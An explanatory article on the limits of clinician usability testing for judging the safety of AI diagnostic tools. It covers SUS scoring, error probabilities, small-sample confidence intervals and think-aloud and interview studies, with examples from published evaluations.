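# What usability testing with clinicians can and cannot show about the safety of AI diagnostic tools

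## How usability, diagnostic accuracy and patient safety differ

AI diagnostic tools use machine learning to suggest, rank or rule out diagnoses, or to flag relevant findings. Some analyze images such as X-rays. Others take a written description of the patient, and many recent ones rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and generates free-text responses. A clinician usually sees the output and makes the final diagnosis.

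Developers measure the accuracy of AI diagnostic tools by comparing their output with known diagnoses. In usability testing, they watch clinicians use the software and ask them what they think of it. Sometimes they also track what happens to patients. Usability results often appear beside accuracy figures in the same paper, and some authors treat a good usability rating as evidence that the tool is ready for clinical use.

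In *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis*, Kaveevorayan, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026) tested the usability of a tool that sorts spinal X-rays into three diseases and three regions of normal spine. Seven radiologists and eight residents tried it in a simulated workflow and filled in the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The overall score was 81.3, which the authors class as excellent. Participants liked the measurements displayed next to the diagnosis and asked for a way to upload films in batches. The authors write that the scores "confirm" the tool can serve as a clinically viable decision aid.

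The score shows that fifteen people found the program easy and pleasant to use. It does not measure the program's accuracy, which was 89.4% on the hospital's X-rays, so about one film in ten was put in the wrong category. In another experiment, five radiologists read 50 films with and without the tool and rated their own confidence, which was 18% higher with the tool. But a radiologist can also become more confident in a wrong reading. The authors list patient outcomes among the questions that their simulated test left open.

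In a second case, clinicians liked a tool that then did poorly on a test of accuracy. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, interviewed seven mental-health professionals and trainees who had tried a program that turns a description of symptoms into a ranked list of psychiatric diagnoses. The participants thought it might cut the time they spent on a diagnosis from an hour to two minutes, and one appreciated the reminders of rare conditions. On 35 cases from licensing exams, the tool's top ten suggestions included the right diagnosis in 22, while a comparison group of three clinicians got 29. With so few cases the gap could be chance, though it is statistically clearer for the top five suggestions (20 against 29). The program ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and a newer one would probably do better. Several participants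 said the tool needed to be more accurate, but the interviews could not have measured how often it would miss the right diagnosis.

*TeleGlaukos* (2026), a pilot of a remote-monitoring platform for glaucoma, separates usability from safety and effectiveness more carefully. Four ophthalmologists gave the platform an average SUS score of 86.25, higher than the spine tool's. The authors make no claim about the effectiveness of its AI module, because they had not set out to measure the module's safety or the quality of its responses.

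### What the terms mean

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the usual definition of usability: the extent to which specified users, in a specified setting, reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. When a radiologist compares today's chest X-ray with last year's, effectiveness concerns whether she gets the right two images side by side, efficiency concerns how much time and effort this takes, and satisfaction concerns how well the experience meets her needs and expectations.

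Users can rate a tool highly in one respect and poorly in another. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (2025), a randomized trial of software that drafts reports on nerve and muscle tests, physicians gave the software 4.0 out of 5 for improving their reports and 1.7 for ease of use. Their satisfaction was unrelated to how much of the output they had to revise.

Perceived usability is the users' own rating of how easy and satisfying a system is. A dermatologist who calls a mole-checking program easy has reported perceived usability, even if she selected the wrong mole. Most of the numbers in this field measure perceived usability. In *Mapping the landscape of standardized usability questionnaires in healthcare*, Berger, Augustin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,342 studies that used such questionnaires and found the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 92.8% of them. They note that these self-report questionnaires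 reflect subjective perceptions.

If the specified goal of a usability test is a correct diagnosis, then effectiveness in ISO's sense is diagnostic accuracy, and a test that measured it would come close to testing safety. The goal is therefore the first thing to look for in a usability study. If the goal is to load a film and find a measurement on the screen, a clinician can achieve it perfectly and still read off a false diagnosis.

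Standalone accuracy, such as the spine tool's 89.4%, is how often the tool's own output is right, with no clinician involved. To score an output as right or wrong, researchers need a reference standard, which *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. For a breast lump, that could be a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. If 100 women have breast cancer and the tool flags 90, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it clears, so a tool that clears 80 of 100 women without cancer has a specificity of 80%. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both vary for the same test, depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had.

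A poor reference standard can make all of these figures misleading. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of AI tools that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, gives the example of a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against tissue examined under a microscope, which means it missed nearly three-quarters of the diseased teeth. A tool that reproduced the label exactly would score 100% against it and miss the same teeth. Reporting rules do not prevent this. The review points out that STARD 2015 and its AI extension, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025), require authors to describe their reference standard but not to show that it is independent of the tool under test.

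Safety is about avoiding harm, which ISO lists as an outcome separate from usability. ISO defines harm from use as negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, whether they affect the user or anyone else. With a diagnostic tool, they mostly affect the patient, who usually neither uses the software nor fills in questionnaires about it. For example, if a tool classifies a man's X-ray as normal and his spinal infection goes untreated for two weeks as a result, its use has harmed him. The tool is safe to the extent that such harm is rare and mild compared with what patients would suffer if clinicians worked without it.

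### Three ways a diagnosis goes wrong

A clinician can misuse the software by opening the wrong patient's scan or entering a symptom in the wrong field, so that the program gives a sound answer based on the wrong input. This is a use error, meaning something the user does or omits that leads to a result the user or maker did not intend. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) describes a home glucose monitor whose owner loaded an expired cartridge of test strips and got a false negative result. Use problems seem to matter commercially as well as clinically, since *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links them to a higher risk of recall.

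A clinician can also operate the software perfectly and still follow wrong output. People tend to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. ISO excludes malfunctions from its definition of use error, so a test that counts only use errors may record no fault when a correctly operated program shows a false diagnosis.

A clinician can also ignore correct output. For example, the program marks a small fracture, but the doctor takes the mark for another false alarm and sends the patient home, so the patient does not benefit from the accurate result.

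Manufacturers rarely discuss user or algorithmic errors in public. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market. Manufacturers named user errors as a potential risk for 30 of them and algorithmic errors for 29.

### How the errors add up

One equation connects these failures to the diagnosis that the patient ends up with:

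> P(final diagnosis wrong) = P(tool wrong) × P(clinician ends wrong, given tool wrong) + P(tool right) × P(clinician ends wrong, given tool right)

P stands for probability. The relation is true by arithmetic for any tool whose output can be scored as right or wrong, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. "Tool wrong" has to mean that the output on the screen is wrong for this patient, whatever the cause. A scan from the wrong patient therefore counts toward the first product if it leads to a wrong output, while misreading a correct output counts toward the second.

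Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and clinicians using it reach a wrong final diagnosis in 70% of those cases and 8% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, the tool is wrong about 100, and 70 of them get a wrong final diagnosis. It is right about the other 900, but 72 of them still get a wrong one. The total is 142 patients, or 14.2%. If the same clinicians working alone would be wrong in 20% of cases, 58 fewer patients in 1,000 would get a wrong diagnosis with the tool.

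That benefit matters because unaided diagnosis can cause serious harm. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (2025) cites estimates that almost 800,000 US patients a year die or suffer permanent disability after misdiagnosis of dangerous diseases.

Some patients do worse with the tool, however, even though the average error rate falls. Suppose clinicians working alone would have misdiagnosed only 30 of the 100 patients on whom the tool errs. With the tool they misdiagnose 70, so at least 40 patients get a wrong diagnosis that they would not have had otherwise. The average benefit also disappears if the tool's error rate doubles to 20% and clinicians behave as before, because the final error rate is then 20.4%, slightly higher than without the tool. The screen may look the same as before, and clinicians who cannot see the extra errors have no reason to lower their ratings.

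The methods of evaluation differ in which parts of the equation they can fill in.

| Method | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| Usability questionnaire | None of the terms directly |
| Observation and interviews | No probabilities, but reasons why clinicians misuse, follow or ignore the tool |
| Simulated-use test | How often users make errors in operating the software, which is one contributor to the terms |
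| Seeded-error test, with some outputs deliberately wrong | P(clinician ends wrong, given tool wrong) |
| Standalone accuracy study | P(tool wrong) and P(tool right) |
| Reader study, in which clinicians diagnose with and without the tool | The final error rate and the unaided rate; both clinician terms, if analysts separate the cases the tool got right from those it got wrong |
| Study in a working clinic | Any of the terms under real conditions, if someone establishes the true diagnoses; harm to patients, if the study is large and long enough |

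How often clinicians accept a tool's output does not show whether the output is correct. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), ten physicians gave an LLM tool a SUS score of 76.8 and adopted 98% of the Western diagnoses it proposed. That adoption rate is excellent if the diagnoses were right. But if 10% had been wrong, at least 8 in every 100 patients would have received a wrong diagnosis, because the physicians changed or refused only 2 in 100. Researchers need to know the true diagnosis in each case to tell which happened.

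*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) describes a study in which 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then diagnosed the same cases with an LLM's suggestions after being warned that these might be wrong. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and what the LLM had suggested, so they could calculate how often physicians' final diagnoses were wrong after correct suggestions and after incorrect ones. However, the aided round always came second and on the same day, which makes it hard to tell how much the LLM helped and how much physicians benefited from seeing the cases again.

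Usability indirectly affects both diagnostic accuracy and patient safety. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, notes that clinicians' performance may depend on when the marks appear, what they look like and how many there are. These are matters of interface design, and a clear, persuasive display may lead clinicians to accept false findings as well as correct ones. For one class of these devices, FDA requires manufacturers to show that clinicians who read the images perform better with the device.

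### From a wrong diagnosis to harm

Even a wrong final diagnosis harms only some patients. A colleague may catch it the next day, or the treatment may be the same either way. The harm also depends heavily on whether the error is a false positive or a false negative, so FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) asks manufacturers to describe the impact of each on patients separately. In its example of a false positive, the patient has an extra scan a short time later. A missed cancer can harm the patient far more than an extra scan.

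Reports to FDA also distinguish malfunctions from injuries. For the devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA had received 489 reports of adverse events, of which 458 concerned malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. These figures don't give a rate of harm per error, because nobody knows how many events went unreported, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* cautions that it is often unclear whether the device caused the event.

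A safety estimate therefore also needs the chance that a wrong diagnosis injures the patient, which can change along with the error rate. Suppose that 5% of the 200 wrong diagnoses made without the tool lead to lasting injury, injuring 10 patients. If the tool mostly prevents trivial mistakes, the remaining 142 errors will be more serious on average. If 10% of them lead to lasting injury, about 14 patients are injured, four more than before, even though the clinicians make 58 fewer mistakes.

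## Usability questionnaires: how they are scored and what a score means

Most published usability scores come from the System Usability Scale (SUS). John Brooke, a usability engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed it in 1986 for comparing office computer systems and later published it as "a quick and dirty usability scale". Users try a product, then rate how much they agree with ten statements about it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements do not mention what the product is for, so researchers can use the same form for a banking website, an infusion pump or a program that reads mammograms.

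### The ten statements and the score

The odd-numbered statements are favorable and the even-numbered ones unfavorable, so a user who absent-mindedly ticks "strongly agree" ten times gets 50, not 100. Hong, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Rehabilitation System for Congenital Muscular Torticollis*, reprint the statements and the scoring rule. For an odd item, the scorer subtracts 1 from the answer. For an even item, the scorer subtracts the answer from 5. Each item then contributes between 0 and 4 points, and multiplying the sum by 2.5 stretches the maximum of 40 to 100:

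> SUS = 2.5 × [sum over odd items of (answer − 1) + sum over even items of (5 − answer)]

Suppose a radiologist has just tried a program that reads chest X-rays and gives these answers:

| Item | Statement, shortened | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would like to use the system often | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | I would need technical help to use it | 1 | 4 |
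| 5 | Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | It has too much inconsistency | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | I had to learn a lot before I could start | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 31, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 77.5. This score is not a percentage, so it does not mean that she completed 77.5% of her tasks or read 77.5% of the films correctly.

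Very different answers can produce similar totals. If the radiologist had strongly disagreed that she felt confident, marking 1 instead of 4 on item 9, her score would have dropped only to 70. Someone who saw only that total could not tell that she lacked confidence.

### Where 68 and 80 come from

Researchers usually compare a score with 68, the average over several hundred earlier usability studies of all sorts of products, and with about 80, which puts a product in roughly the top tenth. Berger and colleagues call 68 the global average and cite a 2009 paper in which Bangor, Kortum and Miller matched SUS scores to adjectives. The radiologist's score of 77.5 means she found the program easier to use than people find the average product.

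Neither number comes from data on errors or injuries. If most software became easier to use, the average would rise, and a diagnostic tool that scored 70 might fall below it without becoming more dangerous. The comparison also fails when researchers alter the questionnaire. Berger and colleagues mention studies that used only eight of the ten items and rescaled the result.

The labels for these scores also vary. Kaveevorayan and colleagues call a score above 68 acceptable, while Russ, Mross and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, call it good. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* calls 68 an "acceptable threshold" and uses a statistical test to confirm that the ten physicians' average of 76.8 exceeded it (p = 0.002). The test shows only that the physicians' average was unlikely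 to be above 68 by chance.

Berger and colleagues also connect the benchmark to safety, writing that health care aims for scores above the average "to ensure safety and efficiency", though they name no target score. They cite a 2011 paper by Zhang and Walji, which proposes a framework for the usability of electronic health records. Supporting the statement would take evidence that health-care organizations aim for above-average scores and that products with such scores harm fewer patients, and a framework is not in itself evidence of either.

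The review recorded which questionnaire each of the 1,342 studies used, who answered it and what kind of product they rated, but not how many errors users made or how many patients were harmed, so its data cannot show whether products with higher scores are safer. It also calls for workflow simulations and safety tests, alongside a questionnaire, for high-risk products such as clinical decision support. Those tests would be unnecessary if a score above 68 ensured safety.

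A very low score suggests that users struggled, and people who struggle with software may open the wrong scan or overlook a warning. A low score is therefore a good reason to look for use errors, though they are worth looking for even when the score is high.

### What the items leave out

None of the ten statements is about whether the output was correct. Items 2, 3 and 8 concern ease of use, items 4, 7 and 10 concern learning and the need for help, and item 5 concerns how well the functions fit together. Item 9, on confidence, and item 6, on inconsistency, come closest to correctness.

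Item 9 covers confidence in using the system, which is different from confidence in its output. A study by Hong and colleagues shows the difference, although the system they tested is not a diagnostic tool. It guides parents through neck exercises for babies whose heads tilt to one side, and the screen turns green when the AI judges a movement to be right. Two physicians, two nurses and four physical therapists filled in the SUS. None answered below 3 on the confidence item, and the average was 3.88. But in the group interviews, one physician and one nurse doubted that green meant the exercise was going well. Hong and colleagues warn that their usability results are not evidence of the AI's performance.

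Users probably take item 6 to be about menus, labels and buttons. Even if they applied it to the diagnoses, they could correctly rate a program that missed every small fracture as consistent. They would discover that a program gave different answers for the same X-ray only by submitting it twice.

Errors can still affect the score indirectly if the doctor notices them. A doctor who sees the program make several obvious mistakes may not want to use it often, and so give item 1 a lower rating. Experiments that measure both ratings and actual performance are needed to show how closely one follows the other.

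### What other questionnaires add

The Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire (PSSUQ), which James Lewis first published in 1992, has 19 items on a seven-point scale. It gives separate scores for the usefulness of the system, the quality of its information and the quality of its interface. If a tool scores badly on information but well on interface, its developer knows to improve how it presents results before redesigning the menus. The SUS produces a single number, which can't show where the problem is. But all the PSSUQ's items are worded favorably, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will rate the tool too favorably.

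Berger and colleagues want researchers to use the PSSUQ more for complex clinical systems. It appeared in 6.0% of the studies they reviewed, and in 11.8% of those on decision support and safety. Developers would learn more from it about what to fix. But its "information quality" rating is still the users' opinion, and a clear, well-organized screen can display a wrong diagnosis.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. These ratings can show that a tool leaves radiologists exhausted even though they find it easy to operate. The performance rating measures how well users believe they did, not how accurate they were, so a radiologist who has missed a tumor without realizing it may rate her performance highly.

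Trust questionnaires come closer to measuring what users think of a tool's output. Russ and colleagues gave a 19-item trust-in-automation questionnaire to 20 patients who had tried an AI system for initial assessment in an emergency department. On a scale from 1 to 5, the patients rated the developers' intentions 4.40 and the system's reliability and competence 3.62. A SUS score would not have shown this difference.

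Whether a trust score of 3.62 is too low or too high depends on how reliable the system is, which the study did not measure. If clinicians trust an inaccurate tool more, they will probably follow more of its errors. A trust score is therefore useful for assessing safety mainly when researchers can compare it with the tool's measured accuracy.

### How much a handful of raters can show

Many SUS averages come from very few people. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, gave the questionnaire to five medical students who had tried a program that plays the part of a patient. This is a training tool and makes no diagnoses, but the authors helpfully print all five scores: 82.5, 82.5, 95, 97.5 and 100. The mean is 91.5 and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread, is 8.4. The usual formula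 for a 95% confidence interval is:

> mean ± t × SD / √n

Here n is the number of raters and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. For five raters t is about 2.78, which gives a margin of 10.4 points and an interval from 81.1 to 101.9. The upper end is above the maximum possible score of 100 because the formula assumes that scores spread evenly on both sides of the mean, which they cannot do when several are already near the maximum. The lower end is more informative, since it suggests that a larger group of similar students might well have averaged in the low eighties.

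Elhilali and colleagues consider this precision good enough for a formative test, which is meant to find problems to fix, and that seems fair. The students' comments were more useful for finding problems than the score of 91.5. The students wanted feedback on how they had done, which the program did not give, and one who was close to graduating rated the program "rather not" helpful for studying.

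The eight clinicians in Hong and colleagues' study gave a mean score of 73.44, with a published SD of 18.01. If these figures are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58 to 89, so the true average among similar clinicians could be well below 68 or well above 80.

But the reported SD of 18.01 looks doubtful, because it is exactly the average of the SDs for the ten individual items. Total scores normally vary less than single items do, because a clinician's high and low answers partly cancel out. The table that lists the item SDs also gives an overall SD of 0.37 on the scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to about 9 points out of 100. If that is the real spread between clinicians, the interval shrinks to about 66 to 81, which still runs from below average to excellent.

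Another problem is that no parents took part, although they will use the exercise app at home. The clinicians watched a demonstration, could operate the product if they needed to, and then rated the whole system, including the app meant for parents. A larger sample of clinicians would not have solved this problem.

The 20 raters in Russ and colleagues' study were patients with non-urgent complaints. Each spent about ten minutes with an avatar that asked about symptoms while sensors recorded vital signs. The average SUS score was 90.6, the highest of any diagnostic tool discussed so far. But the platform prepares its triage category, suspected diagnosis and report for medical staff, none of whom filled in the questionnaire. Russ and colleagues also did not assess diagnostic accuracy.

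They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.44. Alpha measures whether people who answer one item favorably tend to answer the others favorably too. For a questionnaire with k items:

> alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance is the square of the SD. When answers rise and fall together, the totals vary much more than they would if the answers were unrelated, and alpha approaches 1. Berger and colleagues put the SUS's usual alpha above 0.90. With ten items, an alpha of 0.90 means that the item variances add up to about 19% of the variance of the totals. At an alpha of 0.44, they add up to about 60%, so the answers are much less closely related.

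Russ and colleagues attribute the low alpha to a lack of variation. Answers clustered at the maximum for favorable statements and at the minimum for unfavorable ones. The few differences between patients on one item were largely unrelated to those on other items.

This explanation is plausible. The low alpha means that the score is a poor guide to which patients liked the platform more than others, though it does not mean that they disliked it. All 20 patients gave the platform at least 68, including two who said they would not recommend it. Only 12 agreed that the information they received was of high quality.

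### What authors conclude from their scores

Kaveevorayan and colleagues write in their results that a SUS score of 81.3 confirms the clinical viability of their spinal X-ray tool. They are more cautious by the end of the paper, where they call the same score "promising" and say the tool needs validation at several hospitals before wider use. The later wording is much better suited to a simulated test with fifteen radiologists and residents.

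Even the label "excellent", which the paper uses only for scores above 80, depends on a few answers. Fifteen people each answered ten items, and changing one of the 150 answers by one step moves the group average by about 0.17 points. If eight answers had each been one step less favorable, the average would have been 80.0 and the tool would not have been rated excellent.

The raters in *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Chamveha, Chaiyungyuen and colleagues, 2025) were breast radiologists who had used the Thai mammography tool for at least a month, so they knew it far better than people who try a program for an afternoon. The 18 radiologists at the hospital that supplied the training data gave it an average score of 74.17 (interval 69.8 to 78.6), and the 22 at other hospitals gave it an average of 69.20 (interval 62.9 to 75.5).

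The paper calls the two scores a sign of "good clinical acceptance". The second score's interval includes 68, so radiologists outside the original hospital may have found the tool no easier to use than an average product. Neither score measures how often the tool raised false alarms. On the largest test set, it caught 93% of the mammograms with suspicious findings but also flagged about 42% of those it should have cleared.

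Chamveha and colleagues also report that expert radiologists accepted the tool's results in 89.3% of cases from other hospitals. This is better evidence about the output than a SUS score, because the two experts could compare the results with the correct annotations. But the figure depends heavily on what counts as acceptance. The experts graded results from 1 (not useful) to 4 (extremely useful), and a 2 (neutral) counted as acceptance. The 307 cases in which the tool had already agreed with the radiologists on both the finding and its location were accepted automatically. If we keep those 307 and add only the results graded useful or extremely useful, acceptance falls to about 60%.

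In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, the ten physicians rejected only 7 of 400 suggestions (1.75%). The authors count this and the SUS score of 76.8 as high acceptance, and call their findings "compelling evidence" of clinical value. The physicians modified another 24% of the suggestions, including 62% of those on medication, so they did not accept everything automatically. But the authors don't describe using any deliberately wrong suggestions to test whether the physicians would catch serious errors.

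The same physicians gave the tool 4.50 out of 5 for usability but only 3.10 for the accuracy of its diagnoses. Experts scored the physicians' disease diagnoses at 4.41 without the tool and 4.51 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The clear improvements were in prescriptions and precautions. The tool may well be valuable for those, but its usability score is not evidence that it made the physicians better at diagnosing disease.

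Long, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, draw a much more limited conclusion from a higher rating. Their 15 physicians gave an LLM-based tool for hip disease an average of 4.60 out of 5 on a single usability question. The authors say the score reflects how acceptable and clear the physicians found the format of the output, not how usable the tool would be in a working clinic. They also say they did not study how physicians would work with the tool.

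Their other results show why the caution is justified. The tool was right in 85.1% of all 74 cases but in only 6 of the 13 complex ones. On those complex cases, consultants working alone were right 84.6% of the time and less experienced doctors 65.4%. Both groups gave the tool the same average usability rating, 4.60, but when asked about the precision of its diagnoses, the consultants gave it 4.39 and the less experienced doctors 3.51. Asking about the diagnoses directly showed a disagreement that the usability ratings did not, but only comparison with the correct diagnoses could show how badly the tool did on complex cases.

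## Watching and interviewing clinicians: what it finds and misses

A doctor who gives a tool a low questionnaire score may dislike the layout, or she may have been unable to enter the patient's main symptom. Researchers can find out which by watching her use the tool and asking her about it. They mostly do this in formative tests, while the design can still change.

### Think-aloud tests

In a think-aloud test, users say what they are thinking while they work through set tasks. Köhler, Holtz and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in unusual detail in *Evaluating the Prototype of a Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care*. They tested SATURN, a German prototype for helping general practitioners (GPs) diagnose rare and unclear diseases.

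The researchers adapted a published case of Graves disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid, and wrote five tasks around it, such as entering the patient's data and choosing the most plausible of the suggested diagnoses. Five GPs then did the tasks one at a time over video calls, sharing their screens. The moderator prompted them when necessary with questions like "What are you looking at right now?" A short interview followed, with three open questions about what they liked, what needed improving and what they thought overall.

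Afterwards, a researcher went through each recording and noted every problem with a time stamp and quotations. The team combined notes on the same problem from different GPs' recordings and wrote up each problem with its location, likely cause and a recommended fix. They graded a problem as minor if it briefly irritated the user, moderate if it caused detours or delays, and critical if it stopped the user from completing the task.

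All five GPs looked for lab values under common abbreviations, such as TSH for thyroid-stimulating hormone, and could not find them. Four had trouble because they could not enter symptoms missing from the program's list. Some GPs typed such information into a free-text field for notes, but the diagnosis search ignores that field. One of them planned to put daytime tiredness, nightmares and weight loss there.

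The notes field is probably the most important of these problems for safety. A GP could unknowingly leave several symptoms out of the search and get a list of diagnoses that fits only part of the illness. The severity scale could easily underrate this problem, because a GP who thinks the search includes the symptoms is neither irritated nor stuck. The SUS did not reveal it either, as the GPs' median answer to the statement that the system was easy to use was 5 out of 5.

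Think-aloud tests can also record clinical reasoning. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 clinical fellows talked through decisions on four patients while the researchers varied the AI information on the screen. Unlike a log of final answers, transcripts like these can show what a doctor already believed when she turned to the AI.

In *Formative Usability Testing of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, Alvarado, Magee and colleagues used this method on a tool that fills in skin cancer reports from images of stained tissue. Twelve pathologists from seven UK hospitals each reported the same case. To confirm an entry, they had to click an "X", which one pathologist took to mean "delete". Worse, some values they typed in by hand reverted to the AI's original entry. A pathologist could therefore spot a wrong measurement, correct it and still sign a report that contained it. This would raise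 the probability of a wrong final result when the tool is wrong, even if the pathologist's judgment was sound.

The researchers also wanted to know whether pathologists would find such a tool acceptable in their work, but the AI was too inaccurate for them to find out. It had measured a margin on an image that contained no cancer, and many of the areas it marked for possible cancer around nerves contained no nerves. The pathologists talked about these mistakes rather than about whether pre-filled reports would help them. They did like having the images and the report in one system. A test with one case could not show how often the AI made such mistakes, and pathologists might respond very differently to a more accurate version.

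### Interviews and thematic analysis

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher covers the same topics with everyone but can ask follow-up questions. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, spoke to 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore who had used the software with their own patients. Ten gave individual interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, and ten took part in two focus groups.

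The researchers then used thematic analysis, a standard method for turning transcripts into findings. In this method, researchers label passages with short codes, group related codes into themes, and check the themes against the transcripts before defining them and writing them up. For example, they might give one doctor's remark that the AI tended to "overcall certain things" the code "overcalling" and group it under accuracy and workflow, one of the study's three themes. The other two were clinicians' beliefs and confidence, and the culture of the organization. Two researchers coded each transcript independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

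The doctors were right that the AI overcalled abnormalities. The clinic had set a low threshold so that the AI would miss fewer of them, and earlier validation at that threshold had found a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. The AI therefore flagged about 28 of every 100 normal X-rays. The interviews also showed that doctors often waited for the radiologist's report on a flagged X-ray. One said he could not make a decision when the whole heat map lit up.

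Doctors had much less opportunity to notice misses than false alarms. In the validation data, 76.7% of the X-rays that the AI classified as abnormal really were abnormal, and 91.3% of those it classified as normal were normal. During ten weeks in 2025, it classified 410 X-rays as abnormal and 177 as normal. If the validation percentages held in the clinic, about 96 of these results were false alarms and 15 were misses. That is about three false alarms for each of the 31 eligible doctors, but only one miss for every two doctors.

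Radiologists still checked every X-ray, but when the AI had classified one as normal, their report could arrive the next day and go to a vetting doctor. The doctor who had sent the patient home might never learn of a missed abnormality. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess safety outcomes.

Interviews can also uncover specific faults in the output. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, which estimates the risk of death within a year for patients with kidney failure and the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten cases, half of them with the tool, and nine then gave interviews. A chief physician pointed out that the tool's LLM-generated summary had flagged a digestive disease although the value in the record was zero. A resident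 noted that the tool could not detect swelling or subtle changes in a patient's mental state.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians "do not blindly trust the AI; they test it". That matches what the interviewees described, but only one of the nine had five years' experience or less. The researchers also interviewed four clinicians, three of them junior, who did not do the timed cases. Screen recordings from the main study are less reassuring. They show that nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve 2.13 times on average, compared with 0.60 times for three juniors. Three people are too few to say much about junior clinicians in general, though Zhu and colleagues also warn that juniors may accept the output passively. Still, the recordings measured how much people checked, rather than relying on descriptions mostly from experienced clinicians.

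### Heuristic evaluation

Experts can also look for problems without any users. In a heuristic evaluation, they check a design against a list of principles, most often the ten that the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen popularized. *A Comprehensive Comparison and Evaluation of AI-Powered Healthcare Mobile Applications’ Usability* summarizes these principles, which include giving timely feedback, letting users undo mistakes and following familiar conventions. Each expert usually goes through the software alone, notes which principle each problem violates and grades its severity. The team then merges the lists. An expert would probably have objected to the "X" that meant "confirm" even without a test involving twelve pathologists.

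Experts may miss more serious problems, though. In *Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support*, researchers used both methods on a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury. Three experts found 23 distinct problems, all cosmetic or minor. Tests with users found 49, of which the researchers graded ten as major and two as catastrophic. These grades describe usability, so "catastrophic" does not mean that a patient would have died. The users' average SUS score was 77.5, well above the usual benchmark of 68, so an evaluation that used only this questionnaire could have missed both catastrophic problems.

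### How many users find how many problems

The tests of SATURN and many other prototypes involved only five users. The usual justification is a simple formula. If each user has a probability p of running into a problem, the chance that n users all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore:

> P(problem found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, put p at 31%, the average across a large number of projects that he had studied with Tom Landauer. With that value, five users find about 84% of the problems, which Nielsen rounds to 85%. Less common problems are much harder to find:

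| Users who run into the problem | Found with 1 user | Found with 5 users | Found with 15 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 in 100 | 31% | 84% | over 99% |
| 10 in 100 | 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% | 14% |

A team would need 299 users for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in 100.

Nielsen was arguing about how to spend a budget for improving websites. With enough money for 15 users, he would run three tests with five users each and fix the design after each one, so that later tests could catch fixes that failed or created new problems. This is good advice for a formative test, but it gives no reason to think that a medical product is free of dangerous problems after five people have tried it.

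Even the 84% depends on all problems being about equally easy to find. Suppose half of a tool's problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average is still 31%, but five users would find 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or about 54% overall. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, criticize the formula's assumptions about how users differ. The formula worked for simple counts of problems in their own data, but they warn that it could be highly misleading once frequency and severity are considered.

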